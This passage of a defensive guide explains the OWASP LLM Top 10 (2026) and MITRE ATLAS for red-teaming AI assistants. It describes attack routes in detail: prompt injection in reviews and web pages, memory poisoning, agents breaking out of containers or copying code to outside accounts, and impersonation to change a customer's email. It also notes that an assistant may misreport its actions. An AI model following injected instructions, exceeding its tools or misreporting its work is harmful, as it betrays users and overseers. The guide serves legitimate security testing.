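OWASP's document includes a diagram that sorts the categories by their part in an attack. DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) describes its three rings. The outer ring holds the entry points for attacks: Prompt Injection, Supply Chain, and Data and Model Poisoning. The middle ring holds the amplifiers, which are weaknesses that make an attack worse: Excessive Agency, Hidden Context Exposure, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, and Improper Output Handling. The centre holds the harms: Sensitive Information Disclosure, Unbounded Consumption, and Misinformation. For example, a hostile seller might put an instruction to the assistant in a product review (an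 entry point). If the assistant can read every customer's record when it needs only one (an amplifier), the seller might receive a stranger's address (a harm).

The rings are only a rough guide. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026) notes that the middle four have dashed outlines because they can belong to more than one ring. An attack can start with a compromised tool, for instance. The diagram also has no obvious place for the shop's biggest worry, paying refunds to a fraudster.

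### The ten categories

The definitions below condense OWASP's, and the questions apply them to the shop.

| 2026 | 2025 | Category | What it means | A tester's question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt Injection | Input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend | Can text in a product review change what the assistant does for a customer? |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Confidential data gets out through an unauthorised channel | Can Tom obtain Ruth's address from a reply, a log or a tool request? |
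| 3 | 6 | Excessive Agency | The application has more functions, permissions or freedom than its task needs | What is the worst thing the assistant's tools would do if the model asked? |
| 4 | 3 | Supply Chain | A model, dataset or software package from outside is faulty, malicious or fake | Can the developers prove that they run the model file the supplier released? |
| 5 | 4 | Data and Model Poisoning | Someone corrupts the model, or data it learns from or retrieves | Who can edit the help pages, and who checks the edits? |
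| 6 | 10 | Unbounded Consumption | Users can trigger uncontrolled amounts of computation | How much can one message cost the shop? |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | Wrong or unsupported output is credible enough for people or software to act on | Does the assistant invent return rules, and does anything catch the error before it pays a refund? |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden Context Exposure | Users can extract or work out text that only the model should see | What could a customer do after reading the system prompt and tool descriptions? |
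| 9 | 8 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | The search that finds text by similarity of meaning has exploitable flaws | Can Tom's search draw on documents about Ruth? |
| 10 | 5 | Improper Output Handling | Other software uses the model's output without checking it | If a reply contains program code, does the website run it? |

Some categories are easy to mix up. If the assistant wrongly tells a customer that sofas cannot be returned, that is Misinformation. If its answer is correct but contains code that the website then runs, that is Improper Output Handling. Vector and Embedding Weaknesses concern the search itself, so an attack can work even when the retrieved text contains no instructions. For example, a search that runs across all customers' documents before checking permissions may reveal information through the number of results or the time it takes, even if it returns none of the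 documents.

A single flaw can also belong in several categories. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) used the 2025 edition to label 100 security advisories by hand. These advisories are public notices of flaws in software connected with language models. They gave 37 of the advisories more than one label. Of the 18 labelled as prompt injection, at least 12 also involved excessive agency or improper output handling. In one pattern, an attacker's text influenced the details of a tool request, nothing checked those details, and the software ran them as a command. A tester who reported only the prompt injection would leave out the two weaknesses that are easier to fix.

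### Prompt Injection and Sensitive Information Disclosure

The 2026 edition extends Prompt Injection to instructions hidden in images or audio. It also gives more attention to memory, because an injection that the assistant saves to its notes can affect every later session that uses them. Testers therefore need to check again in a new session, since an attack that seems to fail may take effect later.

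According to HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide from a company that teaches hacking, OWASP recommends checking the design for what Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. The shop's assistant has all three, because it reads customer records and product reviews and can send email. Removing any one would close the main route for stealing data, but it might not stop a refund triggered by injected instructions, which needs only untrusted text and a refund tool.

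For Sensitive Information Disclosure, the main addition is a broader list of channels that can leak data. Respan includes tool requests, the model's written reasoning, logs, and even the timing and length of replies, and recommends applying the same redaction rules to each as to the reply itself. The shop might keep Ruth's locker code out of Tom's chat but still send it, in the assistant's logs, to an outside company that monitors the website. OWASP also cites an attack from November 2023 in which researchers got GPT-3.5 Turbo to output more than 10,000 pieces of memorised training data for about $200. Ordinary leaks are usually simpler, and often happen because somebody has connected the assistant to a shared drive that holds documents it should never have been able to search.

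### Excessive Agency and Hidden Context Exposure

OWASP gives three main causes of Excessive Agency. In the shop, excessive functionality means that the tool for looking up orders can also cancel them. Excessive permissions means that the tool only reads orders but logs in to the database with an account that is allowed to change and delete them. Excessive autonomy means that the assistant issues a refund without anyone having to confirm it. A tester can find the first two by reading the tool descriptions and account settings, before sending the assistant any messages.

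The category applies whatever made the model misbehave, whether an attacker fooled it or it misread an honest customer's question. Either way, the remedy is to use ordinary code to limit what the tools can do.

Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disputes the category's high rank, telling the software security company ReversingLabs that restricting agents also restricts their ability to find and repair their own security faults. Maccherone also fears that companies will respond to OWASP's advice by adding more approval steps, and prefers systems that detect failures quickly and learn from them. Microsoft's red team repeatedly got past approval steps, which gives some support to that worry. But a database account that can read only one customer's record limits an agent without relying on a person who may tire of reviewing requests. Quick detection also cannot undo some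 failures, such as sending someone's address to a stalker.

OWASP renamed the 2025 category System Prompt Leakage to Hidden Context Exposure because the system prompt is only part of the hidden context. The category now also includes tool descriptions, policy text that the software retrieves, and rules for handling a task. An SC Media article produced with OWASP reports the advice to assume that people will discover all of the hidden context, keep passwords out of it, and never use it as the only control on who may do what.

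Exposure still matters when the text helps an attacker. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that OWASP's severity scale for this category runs from informational to critical. A line telling the assistant to be polite is informational. The description of the refund tool is more serious, because a fraudster can learn from it exactly what to ask for. Exposing a payment password is also Sensitive Information Disclosure, so a tester who finds one in the system prompt should report it under both categories. The developers should then replace the password, because an instruction never to reveal it would leave it exposed to the next attacker.

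### How OWASP made the ranking

OWASP ranked the risks in earlier editions entirely by practitioners' judgement. For 2026, it gave practitioners' votes three-quarters of the weight and a record of incidents one quarter. The project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI, then built classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to process them. The classifiers sorted 6,639 incidents, and the remaining 14% or so lacked enough detail.

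The project leads gave the vote the most weight because they did not want "one noisy year of data" to overturn experts' judgement (Help Net Security, *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10*, 2026). They thought a quarter of the weight was enough for the data to move a category when it disagreed sharply with the vote.

Help Net Security, Invicti and ReversingLabs all report the weights, but none of them explains how OWASP put votes and incident counts on a common scale. The simplest possibility is a weighted average of two scores:

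ranking score = 0.75 × vote score + 0.25 × incident score

The scores in this table, on a scale from 0 to 100, are invented to show how such a formula would work and do not come from OWASP.

| Category | Vote score | Incident score | Ranking score | With equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | 100 | 5 | 76.25 | 52.5 |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 72 | 80 | 74 | 76 |
| Excessive Agency | 68 | 76 | 70 | 72 |
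| Misinformation | 30 | 90 | 45 | 60 |

Prompt Injection ranks first with almost no incidents because the formula gives the vote three times the weight of the incidents. Its 28-point lead over Sensitive Information Disclosure in the vote therefore narrowly outweighs its 75-point deficit in the incidents. With equal weights, it would rank last of the four.

The ranking depends on how the votes and incidents are scored as well as how they are weighted. Suppose OWASP had taken a weighted average of each category's two ranks and put the lowest average first. Prompt Injection ranked first in the vote and eleventh or lower in the incidents, so its average would be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. If Sensitive Information Disclosure ranked second in both, which would fit OWASP's statement that the vote and the incident record agree closely on it, its average would be 2 and it would have taken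 first place. OWASP therefore probably used scores that reflect how far ahead a category was, or applied some further rule.

### Why prompt injection is still first

OWASP acknowledges that prompt injection would not have made the top ten based on incident counts alone. It attributes this to a "defense effect", in which teams work so hard to prevent prompt injection that few successful attacks reach a public database, and the count therefore understates the risk.

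This could be true. If a bank is rarely robbed because it has a good vault, the lack of robberies is no reason to leave the vault open. But a low count could also mean that few people are trying, or that successful attacks go unnoticed or end up under another name. Evidence that could help decide between these explanations includes:

| Evidence | If OWASP is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
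| Logs of blocked attacks | Many attempts, few of which get through | Few attempts of any kind |
| Applications with weak defences | Many successful injections | As few as in well-defended applications |
| Records from before companies invested in defences | A larger share of incidents | An equally small share |
| A second reading of OWASP's incidents by hand | Few injections filed under other categories | Many injections filed under other categories |

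Shifat and colleagues provide a partial check of the last kind. The most common labels in their 100 advisories were Supply Chain (44), Excessive Agency (20) and Prompt Injection (18). The records had no field for whether a language model was involved, so the researchers had to work this out from the descriptions and the software's documentation. If OWASP's classifiers put each incident in only one category, they could easily have filed an injection that led to a rogue command under Excessive Agency. The two datasets differ, however, because Shifat and colleagues looked only at open-source software over about a year. Their sample of 100 advisories is also small.

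Their data also raises a difficulty for OWASP's explanation. Blocking attacks keeps successful attacks out of the record but not flaws, because advisories often report flaws that nobody has exploited. The defence effect therefore explains a shortage of reported harm better than a shortage of reported flaws, and OWASP drew on databases of both. The choice of database matters a lot for misinformation, which came near the top of OWASP's incidents but appeared in none of the 100 advisories. Its high position probably comes mostly from the database of harms.

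The definition of "incident" also varies. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a separate public collection, includes researchers' demonstrations and red-team findings as well as real attacks. It has an entry for each type of attack in the testing tool garak. Prompt injection would presumably rank higher in a count like that, even if the number of victims were the same.

Other evidence suggests that defences are weaker than the explanation requires. In the large public competition of 2025, attackers succeeded against every model in every scenario it faced. Steve Wilson, who founded the Top 10, told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injections faster than models are getting better at detecting them. If so, the models' own resistance does not explain the low incident count. The safeguards around the models might explain it, or attackers may have easier ways to make money,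 such as asking a support assistant for a password reset.

It is also unclear why the effect should be so strong for only one category. Companies also work hard to prevent data leaks, yet the vote matches the incident record for that category.

OWASP's explanation is plausible but unproven, and prompt injection ranks first because of practitioners' opinion. A better argument for keeping it near the top is that attackers use it to get into a system, while records of harm tend to describe the outcome. A company whose customer list was stolen through a doctored email, for example, will probably report a data theft, not a prompt injection.

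### What moved between 2025 and 2026

Unbounded Consumption rose furthest, climbing four places from tenth to sixth. Excessive Agency rose three places, from sixth to third, although Invicti calls it the biggest climb. Misinformation rose from ninth to seventh, even though voters had placed it near the bottom.

Unbounded Consumption has risen because an attacker can now spend almost nothing and leave the company with a large bill. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one request to an agent can set off dozens or hundreds of operations. A limit on messages per minute doesn't help much when a single message can be that expensive, so OWASP also calls for spending caps. Testers should agree their own spending limit with the shop beforehand, because this test also costs money.

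Improper Output Handling fell furthest, from fifth to tenth, even though OWASP broadened it to include risks such as software automatically loading images named in a reply. EchoLeak used this automatic loading to get data out of Microsoft's Copilot. Advait Patel, who created a security tool for OWASP, told ReversingLabs that the category dropped because those above it became more urgent. The four categories that slipped one place did so only because others moved around them, so their lower ranks don't show that the risks shrank.

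The reshuffle also changed the reference numbers. LLM06 meant Excessive Agency in the 2025 edition and means Unbounded Consumption in the 2026 edition, so a report should give the year, as in LLM06:2026. On 5 August, Eric found that OWASP's main page for the list still presented the 2025 edition as the latest, although the 2026 edition was available elsewhere on the site.

### The separate list for agents

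In December 2025 OWASP published a second list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. The original list treats the model as a component of an application. Once the model has tools, keeps memory between sessions and affects other systems, OWASP considers it an actor and moves the risk to the agentic list.

The agentic categories run from ASI01 to ASI10. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* mentions goal hijacking, in which an attacker changes what an agent is trying to achieve, and rogue agents, which act outside their intended role. The list also covers insecure communication between agents and failures that spread from one agent to others. These categories are useful to the shop because the courier's agent can send the shop's assistant a false claim that a manager has approved compensation. A tester using the original list would ask whether the message changed the model's behaviour and whether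 the refund tool was too powerful. With the agentic list, the tester would also ask how the assistant knows who sent the message and what that sender may approve.

The two lists overlap. Excessive Agency is still on the original list although it is mostly about tools, and OWASP cross-references the two. The original list is probably enough for a help-page chatbot with no tools or memory, but the shop's assistant needs both.

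### What a top ten cannot do for a particular product

The ranking is a judgement about LLM applications in general, so the shop can't use it to decide what to test first. The shop could lose money through its refund tool, which makes Excessive Agency more urgent than Prompt Injection. For a hospital's tool that can only summarise medical notes, Misinformation, in seventh place, might be the most dangerous of the ten. Eric suggests starting with the worst harm the system could cause and then looking for the weaknesses that could lead to it, much as Microsoft's red team does.

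A rank also doesn't measure how likely a flaw is in a particular product or how much damage it would do. The shop could have a trivial prompt injection that changes the assistant's tone and a catastrophic fault in its output handling. It should fix the output handling first, regardless of how OWASP ranks the two.

Some failures fit none of the ten categories well. When a thief politely asks for a new delivery address, the nearest category is Excessive Agency, because the assistant can change an address without proof of identity. Worse answers for customers who write in dialect have no obvious category unless the answers are false. By Meta's account, the fault that let strangers take over Instagram accounts was a missing check in ordinary code. Such faults are common around language models too. Shifat and colleagues found that most of the advisories they studied involved long-established weaknesses,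 such as running an attacker's text as a command, and found no new kind of coding error specific to language models. A red team that worked only from the Top 10 might not look for these older weaknesses.

The list also doesn't specify what access a test requires. Respan recommends naming the feature that makes each category relevant and then checking whether the testers can reach it. A tester with a customer account can learn a lot about Prompt Injection but almost nothing about Supply Chain, which requires examining how the developers obtain and install their software. If the security firm had only a customer account, its report should mark Supply Chain as untested, because a blank or a green tick would falsely reassure the shop about a part of its system that nobody had examined.

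## MITRE ATLAS as a catalogue of attacker behaviour

MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) is a public catalogue of what attackers do to AI systems. Its entries describe actions, whereas most of OWASP's categories describe weaknesses or harms. For example, OWASP would classify a refund tool with no limit as Excessive Agency. The ATLAS entry AI Agent Tool Invocation covers a fraudster getting the assistant to use that tool.

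### Tactics, techniques and case studies

MITRE copied the layout of ATLAS from ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on conventional computer systems. Each column of the ATLAS matrix is a tactic, an attacker's immediate aim, and lists techniques for achieving it. Some techniques have narrower sub-techniques. Mitigations are defences that MITRE links to the techniques they may hinder, and case studies describe whole attacks as sequences of techniques.

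An attacker may want to keep influencing the shop's assistant after the chat ends. In ATLAS, this goal is the tactic Persistence, and one technique for achieving it is AI Agent Context Poisoning. The technique's Memory sub-technique covers planting a false note in what the assistant saves about a customer. MITRE lists Memory Hardening among the mitigations for the technique.

The ATLAS release of 27 May 2026 has 16 tactics and 101 techniques, according to a copy of MITRE's data file in AICSR's *MITRE ATLAS* (2026). CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from a security training company, lists about 170 techniques, including sub-techniques, and 57 case studies. EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, lists 35 mitigations. MITRE now updates ATLAS every month, so the current totals are probably higher.

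Fourteen of the tactics come from ATT&CK. The other two are AI Model Access, the level of access an attacker can get to the model, and AI Attack Staging, preparation for an attack on a particular model. CyberDefenders illustrates these two with an exercise from 2020, in which Microsoft's red team attacked an internal model that approved requests for cloud computing resources. The testers sent the model enough queries to build a working copy of it. They searched the copy for inputs it handled wrongly, then used those inputs to make the real model approve requests it should have refused. They never touched the model's code, so a team that looked only for break-ins would probably have missed the attack.

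The tactics ATLAS borrowed from ATT&CK no longer match the originals exactly. MITRE split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment in April 2026, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026). ATLAS still had a single Defense Evasion column in May, so a red team that uses both catalogues has to map the tactics in one to those in the other.

### Reading one entry

The entry for LLM Prompt Injection shows what a tester can get from ATLAS. MITRE D3FEND's *LLM Prompt Injection*, part of a companion catalogue of defences, reprints the entry's description. The tactic and maturity grade below come from an unofficial copy, insidejob's *LLM Prompt Injection*.

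| Field | Content | Use to a tester |
|---|---|---|
| ID | AML.T0051 | Identifies the technique in a report even if MITRE renames it |
| Tactic | Execution | Places the technique in the attack: the attacker's instructions take effect |
| Maturity | Realized | Shows that real attackers have used it |
| Description | Prompts that make a model "act in unintended ways" | Helps decide whether a finding belongs here |
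| Sub-techniques | Direct, Indirect, Triggered | Separate the routes to test |
| Mitigations | Include logging and restrictions on tool use | Suggest which defences to check |

The description is broader than the tactic field because it also covers injections that give the attacker a way into the system, which is a different tactic, Initial Access. A doctored product review in the shop could serve both purposes, so a report should explain what the injection achieved as well as give the technique's ID.

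The Triggered sub-technique covers instructions that take effect after a user's action or an event in the system. For example, a hidden line in a product review might do nothing until a customer asks for a refund. A tester who planted the line and asked one question about the product would see a normal answer and wrongly record the attack as a failure.

Unofficial copies of ATLAS sometimes include information that doesn't come from MITRE. PromptRiskDB, for example, lists its own "priority score" of 118 for prompt injection.

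### Maturity grades

In September 2025 MITRE added a grade to each technique for the strength of the evidence behind it. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines a technique as Feasible if it has worked in research, Demonstrated if it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system, and Realized if an attacker has used it in a real incident. A red team can therefore raise a technique from Feasible to Demonstrated.

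The grade is useful because no team has time to test 101 techniques properly. If two techniques could do the shop about the same damage, it makes sense to start with the one that criminals have already used, because somebody has found it worth the effort and others may copy it.

MITRE treats maturity as a stand-in for how likely an attack is, but it is a rough one. A single incident is enough for Realized, so a technique used once has the same grade as one that fraudsters use every day. A technique may also stay at Demonstrated because victims haven't noticed its use, as could happen with attacks like ShadowLeak.

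The grade also describes the technique in general, not how well it would work against a particular product. In February 2026 MITRE gave Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation only the grade Demonstrated. A company whose agent can delete customers' orders should still test for this technique early, because the potential harm is great.

### How ATLAS grew

MITRE and Microsoft created the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT, and MITRE relaunched it as ATLAS in June 2021. The figures below come from MITRE (2021), the 2025 update page, Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, AICSR and CyberDefenders.

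| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 13 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 33 |
| November 2025 | 16 | 84 | 42 |
| May 2026 | 16 | 101 | 57 |

MITRE first added generative AI material to ATLAS in 2023. Help Net Security's *MITRE partners with Microsoft to address generative AI security risks* (2023) describes three of the new cases. In one, a malicious website could take over a ChatGPT session through a plugin and steal the conversation. In another, researchers altered a language model to give false facts and uploaded it to a public site. In the third, an attacker could exploit a flaw in MathGPT, a program that answers maths questions, to obtain the key to its paid GPT-3 account. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) reports that MITRE added 19 more techniques in spring 2025, including RAG Poisoning, in which an attacker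 corrupts documents that an application retrieves.

Agents became a major subject that September. Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, worked with MITRE on 14 techniques and sub-techniques that cover what an attacker can do with an agent's memory, settings, stored credentials and tools. MITRE also renamed LLM Plugin Compromise to AI Agent Tool Invocation. According to the training company Practical DevSecOps, MITRE added Command and Control, the tactic of sending instructions to a compromised system, in November.

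MITRE moved to monthly releases in 2026. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that a project with 16 outside organisations, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and several banks, helped develop more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. The project also wrote playbooks for imitating attacks, beginning with prompt injection against company chatbots.

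ATLAS covers more kinds of product than it did in 2021, and more companies contribute to it, so its growth doesn't show that attacks increased at the same rate. As with the OWASP list, a red-team report should state which release of ATLAS it used.

### The OpenClaw investigation

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that can carry out tasks across its user's computer and accounts without continuous human oversight. Users can extend it with "skills" that other people publish. MITRE (2026) investigated four attacks on OpenClaw that became known between 25 January and 3 February 2026, and published its findings on 9 February. Security researchers, not criminals, had found or staged all four.

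In the first case, a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet. The researcher could read credentials for connected services and, by prompting an agent, take full control of its container (the isolated environment it ran in). In the second, researchers hid a malicious prompt in a skill and made the skill look trustworthy by exploiting flaws in the site that distributed it. The skill reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour. In the third, one click on a malicious link let an attacker switch off user confirmation, break out of the container and run commands on the computer itself.

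The fourth was a demonstration by HiddenLayer, an AI security company. In ATLAS terms, it went roughly like this:

| What happens | Tactic | Technique |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads a web page that the attacker controls | Initial Access | Drive-by Compromise |
| The model treats text on the page as instructions | Execution | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect |
| The agent runs a powerful tool without approval | Execution | AI Agent Tool Invocation |
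| The attacker's instructions enter future system prompts | Persistence | AI Agent Context Poisoning |
| The attacker sends new commands from a remote server | Command and Control | Not named in MITRE's summary |
| The agent deletes the user's files | Impact | Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation |

MITRE's summary of the demonstration ends with the remote commands. The last row is an example of what a criminal could do next.

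The investigators mapped each case to ATLAS tactics and techniques, then combined the cases in a single graph of attack routes. The recurring techniques were direct and indirect prompt injection, AI Agent Tool Invocation and changes to the agent's configuration. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, calls such techniques "chokepoint techniques". If several attacks depend on the same step, a defence at that step can stop them all.

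Of these steps, tool invocation is easier to defend than prompt injection because ordinary code can control it. MITRE recommends restricting an agent's tools when it handles untrusted data, and requiring human approval for some actions. For changes to the agent's configuration, MITRE listed mitigations as "still under investigation", although a developer could at least store the settings where the agent can't edit them.

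In the shop, the refund tool is an obvious chokepoint. An attacker might use a false story, a doctored email or a photograph with hidden instructions, but the assistant can pay only through that tool. An employee misled by the assistant's summary could still pay the customer by hand, so testers should also look for attacks that bypass the chokepoint.

Four cases involving one product are limited evidence of which techniques are most likely. MITRE doesn't report how often each technique appeared, and the pattern may partly reflect what researchers like to demonstrate. The claim of novelty is also unclear, because MITRE says it discovered seven techniques unique to OpenClaw but also that all the techniques had been demonstrated or used elsewhere. Some of the techniques in its table, such as Modify AI Agent Configuration, had been in ATLAS since September.

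### Where persuasion belongs

ATLAS is harder to use when an attacker just tells a convincing story. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes such a case from Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. Mandiant's testers told the internal assistant that managed a company's code that it was taking part in an authorised security test, which was true, but a thief could have told it the same thing. They gave it an access token for an account they controlled on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The assistant copied sensitive code to that account, and the company's network controls allowed the transfer because GitHub was an approved site.

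Several ATLAS techniques describe parts of this attack. Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation fits the result. In MITRE D3FEND, *LLM Data Leakage* covers prompts that get a model to reveal private or proprietary information, and *LLM Prompt Crafting* covers the earlier work of refining a prompt until it gets past the defences. Read literally, LLM Prompt Injection also fits, because its description requires only that the model act in unintended ways. Under that description, these prompts "often" make the model ignore its instructions, but they don't have to.

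Two other techniques are closer to deception. Impersonation, which MITRE added in spring 2025, is the natural label for a false identity. AI Agent Clickbait, added in 2026, covers web pages, documents and interface elements that manipulate an agent's decisions with instructions that seem to suit its task, according to Akamai's *What Is MITRE ATLAS and How Do Security Teams Use It?*. However, it applies to content the agent comes across, not to a person talking to it.

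The thief who politely asks the shop's assistant to change Ruth's delivery address is even harder to classify, because the assistant is supposed to grant such requests from real customers. Whether this counts as prompt injection depends on whether "unintended" refers to the action or to the person who benefits.

The label could affect how developers fix the flaw. If the finding is labelled "prompt injection", they might buy a filter, which would miss the attack because the request looks ordinary. If it is labelled "impersonation", they would be more likely to check who is making the request. A tester can avoid this problem by recording the false identity, the tool request and the result separately.

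ATT&CK has had its own entry for social engineering since April 2026. MITRE ATT&CK's *Social Engineering* (2026) defines it as influencing "users" to take actions such as resetting a password or approving a payment. The entry refers to victims' emotions and lists user training as a defence. It mentions AI only as a tool for the attacker, who may use it to imitate a voice.

The entry arguably applies to AI targets anyway. Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* describes it as covering manipulation through any communication channel, and a support chat is one. Two of the entry's three mitigations also work for an AI help desk. One is extra verification for password resets, which Meta's support assistant lacked when strangers took over Instagram accounts. The other is auditing account activity that looks legitimate. The third, user training, has no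 direct equivalent, although developers can train a model to check claims, as He and colleagues did with Qwen3-8B.

Even so, ATT&CK's social engineering entry seems to have been written with people in mind. It doesn't mention AI targets, although other parts of ATT&CK do. In a copy of the data from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, MITRE's research centre, the entry on invisible text characters includes their use to hide prompt injections in emails and documents. For now, a tester could record the deception under the social engineering entry and the assistant's actions under ATLAS, noting that the "user" was a machine. MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026) reports that the October release added more AI-focused techniques, so it is worth checking the current version first.

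### Whose attacks get in

ATLAS case studies come from "real-world attacks or realistic red teaming exercises", according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024). MITRE labels each one as an incident or an exercise. Some guides ignore the difference. CyberDefenders calls the case studies real attacks on real systems, although its opening example is an internal Microsoft exercise. A tester who cites a case to persuade a manager should check the label first.

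An attack can enter ATLAS only if someone notices it and is willing to describe it. Ordinary fraud is probably underrepresented, because a shop that has lost £4,000 to dishonest refund requests gains nothing by telling MITRE, whereas a security researcher gains a reputation by publishing a clever attack on an agent.

Security companies also supply much of the material. Besides the agent techniques, Zenity contributed a case in which an outsider makes Microsoft 365 Copilot give an employee false bank details for a supplier (Zenity Labs describes the attack). Such companies often see new attacks early, but they also sell protection against the problems they study. Akamai's guide to ATLAS, for example, recommends a type of data-protection product against one of the techniques. The catalogue may therefore give more space to threats that security products address.

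Researchers disagree about how complete ATLAS is. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) finds gaps in its coverage of harmful content, attacks that combine text with other media, and the coordination of agents. It also criticises ATLAS for being based on documented attacks rather than anticipated ones. Cisco was presenting its own framework, however. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, published three months later, found strong coverage of prompt injections that spread between agents. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) gives more specific evidence of gaps. It lists threats that were missing from ATLAS, drawn from the research literature and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms caused by AI.

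Monthly updates can fill gaps like these, but they don't show how often attackers use each technique. ATT&CK is more helpful here because it links techniques to known attackers. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) used those links to sort 333 techniques by their number of known users. The top priority group included every technique with ten or more users, and those with six or more if defenders had few data sources for detecting them. The study found explicit cross-references in ATLAS for only 33 ATT&CK techniques, so ATT&CK's figures can't supply much of the usage information that ATLAS lacks.

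Companies that run AI models could supply better figures. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity and matched their behaviour to ATT&CK. According to IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026), 560 of the 832 accounts were used to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware, and 54 were used to move deeper into an already breached network. The sample included only people whom Anthropic had caught and whose methods it could describe in detail. The study also covers attacks carried out with AI, whereas ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems.

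A similar count of attempted attacks on AI applications would be very useful to red teams. Without one, the shop can learn more about what its fraudsters try from its records of disputed refunds and failed identity checks than from the number of ATLAS case studies.

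## Turning the frameworks into attack scenarios

OWASP's list covers what can go wrong in an AI application and ATLAS describes what attackers do, but only the threat model shows which failures matter most for a particular product. Testers combine all three into a testable attack scenario, which specifies the actor, the route, the steps, the target and how testers will know the attack succeeded.

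Suppose a telephone company has a support assistant that can read customer records and change the contact email on an account. The OWASP list prompts testers to ask whether the assistant has more power than it needs, and ATLAS prompts them to ask how an attacker could get it to use that power. The danger of changing an email address is easy to miss unless someone works out what a thief could do next. The company sends password resets to that address, so a thief who changes it can get into the account, move the customer's number to another SIM card, and receive the security codes that her bank sends by text message.

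### The support-assistant scenario

The testers use a copy of the company's systems that contains only invented customers, including one named Joan. Before the first attempt, they write the scenario down:

| Element | Choice |
|---|---|
| Actor | A fraudster with no account at the company |
| Knowledge | Joan's name, phone number and last bill, from a stolen letter, but not her PIN |
| Pretext | "Joan" has lost her phone and can't open her old email |
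| Entry channel | The public web chat, without logging in |
| Target | The contact email on Joan's account |
| OWASP categories | LLM03:2026 Excessive Agency and LLM02:2026 Sensitive Information Disclosure |
| Sign of success | The database shows the tester's address on Joan's account |
| Stop rule | End the attempt when the email changes or after 20 messages; end the whole test if a real customer's data appears |
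| Control case | The real Joan makes the same request and can give her PIN |

The result depends heavily on what the actor knows. A tester who also had Joan's PIN would have every proof the company asks for, and one who had only her name would be easier to stop than many real fraudsters. The company's fraud team probably knows which stolen details turn up in real cases.

The testers check the database to see whether an attack succeeded, because the assistant may misreport what it did. They count disclosure separately. Reading out Joan's home address, or a canary in her record, counts as disclosure even if her email address stays the same, since a fraudster could use leaked information in the next attempt.

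The stop rule keeps the testers from resetting Joan's password or moving her number. Those steps would add little to the finding and could involve text-message systems that nobody has agreed to include. The testers restore the record before each new attempt.

The ATLAS techniques for this scenario, with their identifiers and maturity grades, come from the July 2026 release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026):

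| Step | Technique | Identifier | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fraudster collects Joan's details | Gather Victim Identity Information | AML.T0087 | Realized |
| The fraudster opens the chat | AI-Enabled Product or Service | AML.T0047 | Realized |
| The fraudster asks what the assistant can do | Discover AI Agent Configuration: Tool Definitions | AML.T0084.001 | Demonstrated |
| The fraudster tells the story | Impersonation, or LLM Prompt Injection: Direct | AML.T0073 or AML.T0051.000 | Realized (both) |
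| The assistant looks up Joan's record | Data from AI Services: AI Agent Tools | AML.T0085.001 | Demonstrated |
| The assistant reveals details from it | LLM Data Leakage | AML.T0057 | Demonstrated |
| The assistant changes the email | AI Agent Tool Invocation | AML.T0053 | Demonstrated |
| Joan loses control of her account | External Harms: User Harm | AML.T0048.003 | Realized |

In the exercise, the company gives the testers Joan's details, and they stop before the last step. Writing out the whole sequence still shows where the company could interrupt it. If ordinary code required a PIN before any change of email, Joan would keep her account even if the assistant believed the story. The assistant might still reveal her home address, so the company would need another check before the assistant opens her record.

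The step in which the fraudster tells the story could be labeled in more than one way. MITRE's definition of Impersonation covers tricking any "target", but all the examples are of people deceived by messages, and MITRE lists the technique only under "Enterprise", not under generative or agentic AI. The OWASP category depends on the system prompt. If the prompt tells the assistant to ask for a PIN and the story gets it to skip this, the attack is both prompt injection (LLM01:2026) and Excessive Agency. If the developers never wrote such a rule, the assistant hasn't broken its instructions, and the problem is only Excessive Agency. A tester needs to see the system prompt to know which case applies.

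### The control case

Testing the fraudster's request means little unless the testers also find out what happens when Joan makes it. They use the same chat and opening words in both tests, so that the PIN is the only important difference.

| Joan's request | Fraudster's request | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Fails | The identity check works against this story |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | A plausible story is enough |
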